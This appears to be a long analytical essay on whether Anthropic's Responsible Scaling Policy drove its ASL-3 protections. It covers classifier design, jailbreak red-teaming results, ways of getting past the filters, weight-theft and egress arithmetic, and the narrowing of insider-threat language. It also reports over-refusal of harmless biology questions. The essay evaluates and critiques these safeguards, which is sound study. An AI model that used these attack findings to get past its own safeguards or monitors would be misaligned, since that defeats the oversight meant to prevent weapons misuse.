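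The testimony is fairly good evidence that the RSP helped Anthropic get its classifiers running across the company. An adviser who saw the work describes how the policy helped, and the usual commercial motive for that work was weak. The evidence that the RSP helped with security hiring is much weaker. It consists of Karnofsky's general statement about capacity and one percentage with no comparison figure, and Anthropic had a strong commercial motive for that hiring.

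Outsiders may soon be able to check more of Anthropic's claims. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported in September that Anthropic was giving evaluators lasting access to its safety practices. The evaluators could compare the company's current practice with its public statements. To check its claims about 2024, they would also need hiring requests, research plans and budgets from before and after the policy.

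| Claim | Source | Can outsiders check it? | What would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy framed discussions of headcount and timelines | Anthropic, May 2024 | No | Planning documents and hiring requests from 2023 and 2024 |
| About 8% of employees worked in security-adjacent areas | Anthropic, May 2024 | Partly | Public staff profiles for a rough count; company records for a definition and the share before the policy |
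| The company fell short of its policy in four small ways | Anthropic, October 2024 | Partly | The published policy for the requirements; internal test reports for the dates and methods |
| The policy led to stronger classifiers | Anthropic and Karnofsky, February 2026 | The classifiers, yes; the cause, no | Outside testing for the classifiers; research plans from before and after the policy for the cause |
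| ASL-3 came at a reasonable cost | Anthropic, February 2026 | No | Spending on security, the running costs of classifiers and lost sales |
| The policy built up security capacity faster | Karnofsky, February 2026 | Partly | Dated job advertisements for hiring; internal budget requests for the reasons |
| Staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant | Karnofsky, February 2026 | Partly | Successive policy texts for the ambiguity; internal messages for the disagreement |
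| Anthropic meets the lower reading of ASL-3 without egress controls | Karnofsky, February 2026 | No | An independent security audit |
| The biology safeguards cost the company business | Amodei, quoted by thezvi, October 2026 | Partly | Refusal rates on harmless biology questions across rival models; records of lost customers |
| Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models until it had stronger cyber safeguards | Amodei, reported by Constantin, October 2026 | Partly | The public release date; internal records of when the models were ready and why the company waited |

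## The activation of ASL-3 protections in May 2025

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time when it launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had first described them 20 months earlier and published a detailed plan for them seven months before the launch. Outsiders can therefore compare what the company said it would build with what it later said it had built, which they can't do for most of its claims about hiring and priorities.

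### Promises and plans

In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic called its main ASL-3 commitments "difficult, binding constraints that may become relevant in the next year or two", a forecast that turned out to be good. On security, it committed to making theft of the weights unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states. The measures included keeping the weights in a few restricted places, requiring more than one person's approval for sensitive actions, allowing only approved software on employees' machines and setting decoys for intruders. Anthropic said it had already started this work. On misuse, it promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model until leading experts had tried and failed, over many dozens of hours per topic, to get seriously dangerous help from it.

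The security measures were due before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model, not just before it sold one, because a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist. But in the documents it published in May 2025, Anthropic dates the activation to the launch of Opus 4 and gives no dates for individual controls, so it is unclear how well the company protected the model's weights during testing.

Anthropic kept two smaller promises only in part. It had said it would publish a fuller list of its ASL-3 security measures after RAND released its report on securing model weights. RAND did so in 2024, but the closest Anthropic has come to a fuller list is its May 2025 report, which covers a selection of the measures. Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. A critic complains in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that by the launch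 of Opus 4, the policy contained ASL-4 capability thresholds but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" promised in 2023. Anthropic did assess Opus 4 before launch and concluded that it didn't need ASL-4 protections.

The October 2024 plan was much more specific, listing four layers of defence against misuse and 17 groups of security controls. Anthropic said many of the security measures were already in place but didn't say which. The plan is therefore a poor baseline for measuring progress over the next seven months, because some of what Anthropic reported in May 2025 may have been finished before October 2024.

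### Why Anthropic activated the protections

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to launch under ASL-2. But it had improved on some of the proxy tests for weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to come near the threshold soon. After the launch, the company decided to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3 whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted to have the protections ready before they became compulsory and to start finding their faults early.

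Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some of the outside experts who probed it for dangerous abilities said it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it did not determine that the model had done so. It said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing was reassuring.

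In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the activation as proactive and said its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. The original decision was proactive, because Anthropic made it before it had the results for Opus 4. But those results then raised enough doubt that its policy ruled out a launch under ASL-2.

The order of events is the best evidence in this case for a forcing function. Anthropic treated the rule as likely to apply and started preparing before it had the results. If it had waited, it would have had a finished model but no classifiers, and the rule would have barred it from launching. The invented company with the $5 million safeguard would also prepare early if it believed its own commitment.

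Anthropic released a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time. It also improved on 3.7 Sonnet, but by less, and the company kept it under ASL-2, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* notes. So Anthropic applied the stronger protections only where its rule required them. If worried staff would have built the same safeguards without the rule, one might expect them to have covered both models. But the staff may have been less worried about the weaker model, or the threshold may have let the company leave Sonnet 4 less protected than it would otherwise have been.

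### A trial that did not settle the question

Later evidence on whether models like Opus 4 help novices with dangerous biology remains ambiguous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this question in a physical laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025, just after the launch. In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without safety classifiers.

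The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without access (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

Too few people succeeded in either group for the trial to have much chance of detecting a moderate benefit, so it doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculated afterwards that a trial like theirs would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, and would miss even a tripling about a quarter of the time.

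Their other results lean towards a small benefit. About 69% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks. It suggested that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62.

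Anthropic's threshold concerns real weapons, which the trial could not test directly. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some steps. Because participants could switch between companies' models, the results also don't isolate the effect of Opus 4. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic shares safety findings, helped fund the trial and commented on its design but had no authority over it.

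If Anthropic had had these results in May 2025, it could have used them to justify either activating the ASL-3 protections or holding off. A company that wanted to avoid the cost of classifiers could have cited the main result, while a more cautious company could have cited the wide margins of error. If the rule had required proof of danger, this trial would not have obliged Anthropic to add to its baseline protections.

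### How the security controls work

Anthropic said it had added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3, and it described a few of them in detail. The example of a hypothetical criminal gang trying to steal the model weights shows what those few do.

A gang might start by emailing an Anthropic engineer a file containing malware. Anthropic's machines run only programs on an approved list, called an allowlist, so the malware shouldn't start. Anthropic claims this protection only against less sophisticated malware. A skilled attacker might exploit a flaw in an approved program.

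To reach the weights, an employee must confirm their identity with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. An attacker who gets past the allowlist and takes over an engineer's account is therefore much less likely to reach the weights, although a second employee who approves requests without reading them could undo much of the benefit. Anthropic had discussed this control in a post in July 2023, two months before it published the RSP, so the idea did not come from the policy.

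The gang might bypass the request system by secretly adding a few lines of code to the software that surrounds the weights. For the most sensitive code, Anthropic now requires cryptographic signatures on every change and extra reviews of some changes, and it names the team responsible for each critical part. It uses Claude to help review routine changes so that the checks don't slow its engineers too much.

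If all of this fails, the gang still has to get the file out. Egress bandwidth controls, which Anthropic considers the most experimental of its measures, slow this down by limiting how fast data can leave. The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. The figures below are invented because Anthropic publishes neither the size of its models nor its bandwidth limits.

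A one-terabyte weight file is 8 million megabits. Over a connection that carries 10,000 megabits per second, copying it out takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. If a control limits the connection to 10 megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. If the security team needs two days to notice the unusual traffic and cut it off, the limit would leave thieves with about a fifth of the file instead of all of it.

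A thief could shrink the file, perhaps to a quarter of its size, by storing each number in the model less precisely, with some loss of quality. The slow copy would then take about 2.3 days, barely longer than the security team takes to respond. Also, if the company's ordinary work requires 1,000 megabits per second to leave the same environment, it can't set the limit any lower, and the full file could leave in just over two hours. To make the limit strict, engineers have to find out what data leaves the system, why, and whether it could take another route.

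Anthropic wrote that this work had been "a forcing function" for understanding how data leaves its systems, and that it had improved the company's ability to detect and respond to intruders. That partly answers Karnofsky's worry that egress controls drew attention away from ordinary security, because knowing where data goes also helps protect customer records and source code. But at launch Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and expected to reach rates low enough to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time".

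### From the plan to the launch

The table compares each item in the October 2024 plan with the May 2025 activation report. "Confirmed" means Anthropic reported the main measure as in place, and "partly" means it reported only some of the main elements or described them vaguely. All entries are based on Anthropic's own statements.

| Planned in October 2024 | Status in May 2025 | What Anthropic reported |
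|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | | |
| Vetted exemptions for trusted users | Confirmed | A vetting system, with continued monitoring of exempt users |
| Real-time classifiers | Partly | Running on Opus 4, but at first only for biological weapons |
| Slower, more thorough monitoring after the fact | Confirmed | Offline monitoring on all platforms |
| Jailbreak detection and rapid response | Confirmed | A bug bounty, threat intelligence and a procedure for retraining classifiers |
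| **Security** | | |
| Clearance levels and compartments for sensitive information | Partly | Access by role; nothing on clearance levels |
| Research tools that avoid direct access to weights | Not mentioned | |
| Full inventory of software | Not mentioned | |
| Checks on outside software | Confirmed | Scanning of dependencies and verification of packages |
| Proof of where software came from | Confirmed | A secure build process with signature checks |
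| Only approved software on employees' devices | Confirmed | Allowlisting |
| Prompt updates for employees' devices | Not mentioned | Device health monitoring is the nearest item |
| Hardware from vetted suppliers | Confirmed | A restricted list of vendors |
| Executive Risk Council | Not mentioned | |
| Temporary, jointly approved access to weights | Confirmed | Two-party control |
| Infrastructure defined in code and reviewed by security staff | Partly | Security reviews; nothing on defining it in code |
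| Cloud configuration standards and regular audits | Partly | Standards; nothing on regular cloud audits |
| Outside attack exercises | Confirmed | Penetration tests and red-team exercises |
| Central collection and analysis of logs | Confirmed | Central logging with automated analysis |
| Monitoring of access to weights | Partly | Listed as a measure, with little detail |
| Decoys for intruders | Confirmed | Honeypots |
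| Sweeps for listening devices and break-in exercises | Partly | Layered office security and guest controls; no sweeps or exercises |

Anthropic confirmed 11 of the 21 items, partly confirmed six and did not mention four. It was describing a selection of its controls, and some of the missing items, such as frequent software updates, overlap with what ASL-2 already required, so the omissions don't show that the company dropped the work. Still, these are routine tasks that would be easy to neglect.

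Anthropic's October 2024 plan did not mention egress bandwidth limits, the most prominent of the May 2025 controls. Anthropic may have left them out to avoid warning attackers, or it may have adopted them over the next seven months. If it adopted them then, it took on a difficult new project close to the deadline, which would explain why the limits were still preliminary at launch.

The staffing figure is harder to reconcile with a surge of effort. Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related areas, just inside the range it had expected ASL-3 to need but down from 8% a year earlier. If the two figures cover the same kinds of job, security's share of staff fell by about a third as the deadline approached. In that case, the number of security staff rose only if total headcount grew by more than 54% that year.

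Anthropic was fairly open about the work that remained. Its list began with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some people or systems could still get round them. It also wanted to find and fix weaknesses faster, automate more of its checks, bring in outside experts more often and improve its defences against sophisticated insiders, whom it had excluded from the scope of ASL-3 eight days before the launch.

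### What outsiders verified

No outsider has publicly confirmed that any of the 17 security items was in place and working at launch. Anthropic said that outside auditors had reviewed its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but it did not name the auditors or publish their findings. It also held several general security certifications, some of which required audits. These are evidence that Anthropic ran a serious security programme, but they do not certify compliance with ASL-3, and Anthropic did not link them to particular items in the plan.

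The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to "develop plans" to audit its security and to share the findings with management, so the company could meet it before anyone had finished auditing the controls in operation. The misuse safeguards received more outside scrutiny because Anthropic invited people to attack its classifiers, though it ran those programmes and reported the results itself.

An independent audit might have settled a public dispute over whether Anthropic was meeting its security commitments. Anthropic stores its weights with cloud companies, and *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post by the user Habryka, argues that the weights can be no safer than those companies' data centres. ASL-3 is meant to protect against corporate espionage teams, so on this view Anthropic must be able to withstand such a team inside Google, Microsoft or Amazon, and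 Habryka doubts that it can. Jason Clinton of Anthropic's security staff replied under the post that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant that a data centre provider could not extract the weights even if its top executives backed the attempt. In its activation report, Anthropic says only that partners must have equivalent controls, which may do little against a partner's own leadership.

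The misuse safeguards had a gap that nobody reported at launch. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed the safeguards, until April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the process that would have sent suspicious conversations for review. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, and it considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

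In version 1.0 of its RSP, Anthropic promised that automated detection would also cover internal use, including training and red-teaming. The ASL-3 standard it applied in May 2025 had no separate requirement of that kind. So although the safeguards were running on the public product at launch, they didn't cover a large group of users, and neither the company's written case for compliance nor its outside testing revealed the gap.

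### How hard the deadline was

Anthropic chose the launch date, so having the protections ready by then is weak evidence that it hurried to build them. Outsiders would see a compliant launch whether the company had started early, delayed the model or set the standard to match protections it already had. They could tell these cases apart with dated records of when the model was ready to sell and when each control began working, but Anthropic has published neither.

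Anthropic also decided what counted as meeting the standard. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adopted a "largely qualitative" reading of the requirement to withstand persistent misuse. Under this reading, the company had to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone obtain such a weapon and put "significant obstacles" in their path. Anthropic acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly, for instance as also requiring protection against less likely dangers. It replied that universal jailbreaks had been easy to find when it made the commitment, which was meant to change that.

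That is a sensible aim, and perfect safeguards would have been impossible. But it is looser than Anthropic's 2023 promise, which required experts to try to extract dangerous help and fail. By launch, testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic judged that it had met the standard partly because it had fixes for them. Nobody outside the company had the authority to overrule that judgment.

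Even so, it is hard to explain Anthropic's early start without the policy. Anthropic described the protections in 2023, set out a plan in 2024 and committed to applying them to its next leading model before it knew how that model would perform. The claim that the policy acted as a forcing function is weakest for controls such as allowlisting and joint approval. Anthropic says other security-conscious companies use these controls, so it might have adopted them anyway, and the policy may have affected only the timing.

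The claim is stronger for the biology classifiers, which few customers would have asked for, and for egress limits strict enough to stop the theft of a model. In both cases the deadline seems to have produced a first version that worked but was unfinished. The classifiers covered only one of the four kinds of weapon in the threshold, and the egress limits were not yet as low as Anthropic wanted. Anthropic has kept the protections in force since, although it had reserved the right to remove them. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's 2026 policy commits it to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

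## Tests of the misuse safeguards built for ASL-3

Anthropic and Karnofsky both cite the classifier guards as their main example of what the policy achieved. Outsiders can check this example better than most other examples, because anyone with an account can try to get past the classifiers.

### From written rules to a working filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes the Anthropic researchers' method. It starts with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry and forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

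A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes both permitted and prohibited questions, along with answers to them. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples to produce more, and have a model invent new attacks based on known kinds of jailbreak. They also add ordinary harmless material, collected from contractors rather than customers, so that the classifiers learn not to block it. If a new danger appears, staff can change the rules and generate new examples.

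The researchers use this material to train two language models as classifiers. One screens the user's prompt. The other follows the answer as the main model writes it and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, the system cuts the answer off. Training penalises the second classifier for its error at every token, so it learns to recognise a harmful answer early.

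Suppose the limit is 0.7 and the estimates after four successive tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.75 and 0.4. The system stops at the third token, even though the estimate would have fallen at the fourth. Whether it stops therefore depends on the highest estimate so far, which is max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ) after *t* tokens. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier performed better when they also trained it on this maximum.

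### The first tests

Sharma and colleagues first invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack a prototype. They recruited them through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay people to report flaws). Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range from 3,242 to 7,417.

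Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with detail similar to the unguarded model's.

One participant seemed to have succeeded, but the fault was in the software around the classifier, which could send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms was a much larger failure of this kind.

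The total number of hours makes the test sound more thorough than it was. It averages about 12 hours per person invited. Some participants must have spent much longer, but the total doesn't show what a skilled team could do in a month of full-time work.

The prototype also refused too often for everyday use, so the researchers built an improved version focused on chemical weapons and tested it automatically on jailbreak attempts it had not seen in training. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that these classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The improved version raised the refusal rate on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

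The paper doesn't show that a single system was both hard for people to beat and practical enough to sell, because human attackers tested the strict version and the low overhead was reported for the more lenient one.

With an extra 0.38% of refusals, the classifiers would block about 3,800 more requests per million. If one request in a million comes from someone who wants a weapon (an invented figure), at most one of those 3,800 would be dangerous. Almost everyone who runs into the filter is harmless, so a company has a commercial reason to loosen it.

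### Cheaper successors

A year later, Anthropic's researchers reported large reductions in both refusals and added compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that refuses 0.05% of production traffic. Its main classifier reads the prompt and the answer together, which takes more compute, so a lighter first check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the main classifier.

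For example, if the first check uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the full classifier uses 100, and the first check sends 2% of exchanges to the full classifier, the average is 1 + 0.02 × 100, or 3 units instead of 100. Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold saving. But they compare the new system with their own more compute-intensive version of the combined classifier, so dividing the earlier paper's 23.7% by 40 would not give the new system's compute overhead.

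Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system, and no attack got answers to all eight test questions.

Some of the saving comes from probes, small detectors that read the main model's internal activity instead of analysing the text from scratch. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, warns in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that probes make the layers of defence less independent because they rely on the same activity inside the model. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both layers miss the same attacks.

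The low average refusal rate is also a poor guide to what biologists experience. If biology makes up 1% of traffic (another invented figure) and all the refusals occur there, an overall rate of 0.05% means the system blocks 5% of biology questions. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in 2026, also seem to have erred on the side of caution. When Gleave asked how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and passed him to an Opus model.

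With Fable 5, Anthropic also introduced classifiers against cyberattacks. Its *Fable safeguards jailbreak framework* lists the harms these classifiers are and are not meant to prevent, and proposes a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Gleave thinks a wide safety margin like the one that blocked his sake question cannot work for cybersecurity.

### Testing by outsiders

Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of their system. This scrutiny is useful, but the developer invited it. Two other sources give the testers' view.

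In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK institute said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak a model on a narrow set of biological misuse requests that its safeguards were meant to cover. They needed about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model on other harmful requests. The extra protection therefore slowed the experts by a factor of about 30. Davies said some safeguards were improving but all remained vulnerable.

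FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Costs differed between models by a factor of more than 100, which implies that the weakest would cost less than about $140 to jailbreak.

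The $14,000 is a lower limit only for the attacks FAR.AI tried. An attacker with a better idea might spend less, and one with no good ideas might spend far more and still fail. The sum is modest for an organised group, though perhaps not for a lone novice.

FAR.AI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of both companies that came out best, though its work with them might make readers suspicious. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI fully bypassed GPT-5's real-time safeguards before the model's release, in time for OpenAI to deal with the problem. FAR.AI also bypassed some of Claude Opus 4's safeguards soon after its launch, in a test that became part of the argument under Karnofsky's essay.

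### Is ten hours enough?

Oliver Habryka was the commenter who estimated that jailbreaking any model takes about ten hours of effort; thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* names him when quoting the same comment. Habryka also wrote the post that questioned Anthropic's cloud security. He thinks the classifiers may well satisfy the ASL-3 commitments as written, but he sees at least a 75% chance that jailbreaking will remain at most a moderate obstacle. He had spent only about five hours thinking about the subject, by his own account.

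Habryka's ten-hour figure refers to jailbreaks for particular questions, which he considers the relevant comparison. He notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nobody had published a universal jailbreak that was easy to develop, and that the UK institute's published procedure had taken many months of work.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because the attacker they have in mind is a novice. They argue that a novice needs detailed, accurate answers to the great majority of the questions that come up in a project, and cannot tell when an answer is wrong.

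Suppose a weapons project needs answers to 60 questions that the classifiers would block. If each question requires a new jailbreak that takes ten hours to find, the attacker faces 600 hours of work, or about 15 full-time weeks. A universal jailbreak that took 40 hours to find would get all 60 answered after one week. But an expert who needs help with only two questions would spend 20 hours, even without a universal jailbreak. Habryka's estimate is therefore much more damaging if the attackers are already skilled, or if a jailbreak for one question often works on the next.

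A commenter named Drake pointed out that Habryka's example involved a chemical weapon, which the protections didn't cover. He expected it to be much harder to get answers to biological questions, especially with the classifiers of 2026. But he agreed that focusing on universal jailbreaks isn't well justified if attackers have their own jailbreaking specialists.

The example probably came from FAR.AI's roughly six-hour test of Opus 4, which thezvi covered in *Claude 4 you safety and alignment*. A member of the team behind the example joined the discussion, confirmed that Drake was right and apologised for missing the footnote that limited the protections to biology. The team had since found a way past the biological filters too, after roughly 40 person-hours of work. The method was general enough to extract information in a range of settings. The team reported it, and Anthropic patched it.

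Forty hours is four times Habryka's estimate, and the team members were specialists, so the result is evidence that the safeguards are harder to break than Habryka thought. But participants in Sharma and colleagues' study spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and the safeguards now look weaker than that suggested. The hole was patched only because the team reported it, which someone building a weapon would not do. The team member did not know how likely it was that more such holes remained.

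Another commenter in the thread points out that an attacker has to send many suspicious prompts during those hours, which gives the company's monitoring a chance to catch them. Detection helps only if it has consequences for the attacker. Gleave considers account bans weak at present, because resellers make it cheap to get another account, and he suggests requiring a minimum deposit instead. A different commenter asks whether the recipes that jailbroken models produce would actually work. A novice who gets several plausible answers may have no way to tell which one is correct. Testers can't safely check by following the recipes, so a jailbreak that they count as a success may be of little use to an attacker.

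### Whether the classifiers work, and why they exist

The tests give good evidence that classifier guards make a narrow class of misuse much harder. With the guards in place, users can no longer copy a jailbreak from the internet and ask whatever they like. Against a novice working alone, that may be most of the protection that safeguards can offer. The evidence is much weaker that the guards would hinder a group with skilled jailbreakers, which could easily spend 40 hours or $14,000. Anthropic itself says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

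None of this shows that the RSP caused Anthropic to build the classifiers. The most relevant evidence in the technical papers is a footnote where Sharma and colleagues say they did the work as part of Anthropic's RSP commitments. They wrote it in early 2025, a year before the company was defending the policy's record, so they were not writing with hindsight. But the researchers might have chosen the project without the RSP. Karnofsky also calls the project relatively quick, and a quick project needs less outside pressure to get started than a long one.

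Davies's comparison comes closer to evidence about cause. He attributes the recent gains to targeted investment by companies, not to more capable models. If safeguards had improved only because companies grew, those against other harmful requests would probably have become harder to get past too, but that still takes ten minutes. Companies evidently chose to protect biology in particular, though they may have done so because of the frameworks or because of the fears that prompted the frameworks. The leaderboard is also consistent with both explanations, because OpenAI, whose model matched Anthropic's, has a framework of its own.

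## Changes to the required safeguards as deadlines approached

Outsiders can test Anthropic's classifiers by attacking them, but they can judge the security of its model weights from little besides the text of the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic changed that text on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the standard.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP listed specific measures. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with descriptions of the result it wanted, so that it could adapt the measures as it learned more. A small change of wording can therefore matter a good deal. The ASL-3 security standard, for example, requires strong protection against most attempts to steal the model weights, and the policy lists the attackers this covers. If Anthropic removes an attacker from the list, the standard becomes easier to meet even though the company's defences haven't changed.

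### Insiders with access to the weights

Both versions of Anthropic's policy from spring 2025 list "internal employees" as attackers, with a footnote that limits what the company must do about them. The footnote in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) took effect on 31 March, and Anthropic replaced it 44 days later.

| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
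| What the controls must mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Whom the standard leaves out | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| What the terms mean | No definition | A basic insider has no access, standing or temporary, to systems that process the weights. A sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access. |
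| When Anthropic will do more | As it prepares for ASL-4 | As it prepares for "higher security levels" |

The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. An engineer who knows nothing about hacking is a sophisticated insider if she can request an hour's access to a server that runs Claude, while a gifted hacker in the finance department is a basic insider if finance staff can't get into the systems that process the weights. The insiders dropped from the standard are therefore presumably the researchers who train the models and the engineers who keep them running. Anthropic was moving such staff from standing access to temporary permissions that a colleague approves, but they remain outside the standard because anyone who can request temporary access still counts as sophisticated.

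After the 14 May amendment, Anthropic no longer had to show that its controls would stop an engineer from stealing the weights, so evidence that one engineer could steal them would no longer count against the company's claim to meet ASL-3. The amendment did not remove any controls. An engineer who tried to steal the weights would still need a colleague's approval and would still face the egress limits.

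A year earlier, in May 2024, Anthropic had named the takeover of an insider's device as its greatest security risk. In such a takeover, the employee is honest and an outsider uses their identity. ASL-3 still covers the attack if the outsider belongs to a criminal gang. This kind of attack is also easier to defend against than a malicious insider. An intruder may not know what to say when a colleague asks why the engineer needs the weights at midnight, whereas a malicious engineer can give a plausible reason, knows which alarms exist, and can wait months for a task that really involves the weights. Joint approval helps against both, but much more against an intruder. Anthropic's October 2024 plans addressed both dangers and included an insider threat programme and simulated insider attacks by outside testers.

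Anthropic explains the exclusion in its changelog. At the weapons threshold, it is concerned about many people using an unguarded model. It thinks a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft of the weights, and that the relatively few employees who could steal them don't change the risk much. At the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research, it is mostly concerned that an AI system could sabotage the company from within, which does not depend on theft.

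The point about jailbreaks is reasonable, but the point about numbers is weaker than it seems, because a single thief is enough and Anthropic can't recall weights posted online, whereas it can patch a jailbreak. Suppose 200 employees can reach the weights and each has a one in 1,000 chance of stealing them in a given year (both figures are invented). The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If each has a one in 100,000 chance, it is about 0.2%. The risk therefore depends heavily on how trustworthy these employees are, as well as how many there are, and the changelog doesn't assess their trustworthiness. The argument may also go too far, because if theft contributes so little to these dangers, it is hard to see why both thresholds still required ASL-3 security after the amendment.

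Anthropic describes the change as "a minor revision", and there is a good case that it was only clarifying the standard. In version 2.1, the main text already put state programmes that target the company through "insider compromise" out of scope, while the footnote excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. A reader couldn't tell whether the standard covered a clerk bribed by a foreign government. Staff also disagreed about insiders with authorised access, and Karnofsky considers the stricter reading unrealistic. Under the policy, Anthropic is supposed to clear up unintended ambiguities in the next version. It was also about to certify that it met the standard, so it had reason to settle what the standard covered.

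This explains the change for state-compromised insiders quite well, but it doesn't explain the rest of the change. Employees without access to the weights are unlikely to steal them, so most insider risk must come from those with access. Anthropic had promised to mitigate "most insider risk", which is hard to reconcile with excluding everyone who has access. In the changelog, Anthropic also describes and defends the change as an exclusion, not a clarification.

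The timing also counts against Anthropic. Its reasoning did not depend on anything that happened in April or May, so it could have made the same argument on 31 March, when it reissued the whole policy without changing the footnote. But by May, a launch was days away, and a security shortfall could have halted the training of comparable models.

In his comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka says he told people to assume that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them. He also thinks parts of the ASL-3 text were unachievable.

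### The promise to define ASL-4 first

In May 2024 Anthropic renewed its 2023 promise about ASL-4, saying it would publish that level's thresholds and evaluations before beginning work that required ASL-3. The order matters because a company that sets a threshold after it already has a very capable model will be tempted to set it just above that model's capabilities.

Anthropic kept about half of this promise. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, and split the threshold for automated AI research in two. It came out 52 days before Opus 4 launched in late May. Opus 4 was probably already well into training when Version 2.1 came out, so even the thresholds may have come after work on the model had begun.

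Anthropic never produced the promised tests. In October 2024 it stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required itself to make a case, on all the evidence, that a model was far enough below each threshold. It said that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand, and that fixed tests might miss new dangers. In version 2.1, it dropped the promise. It explained that because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", defining each level's tests in advance would add needless complexity. It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections.

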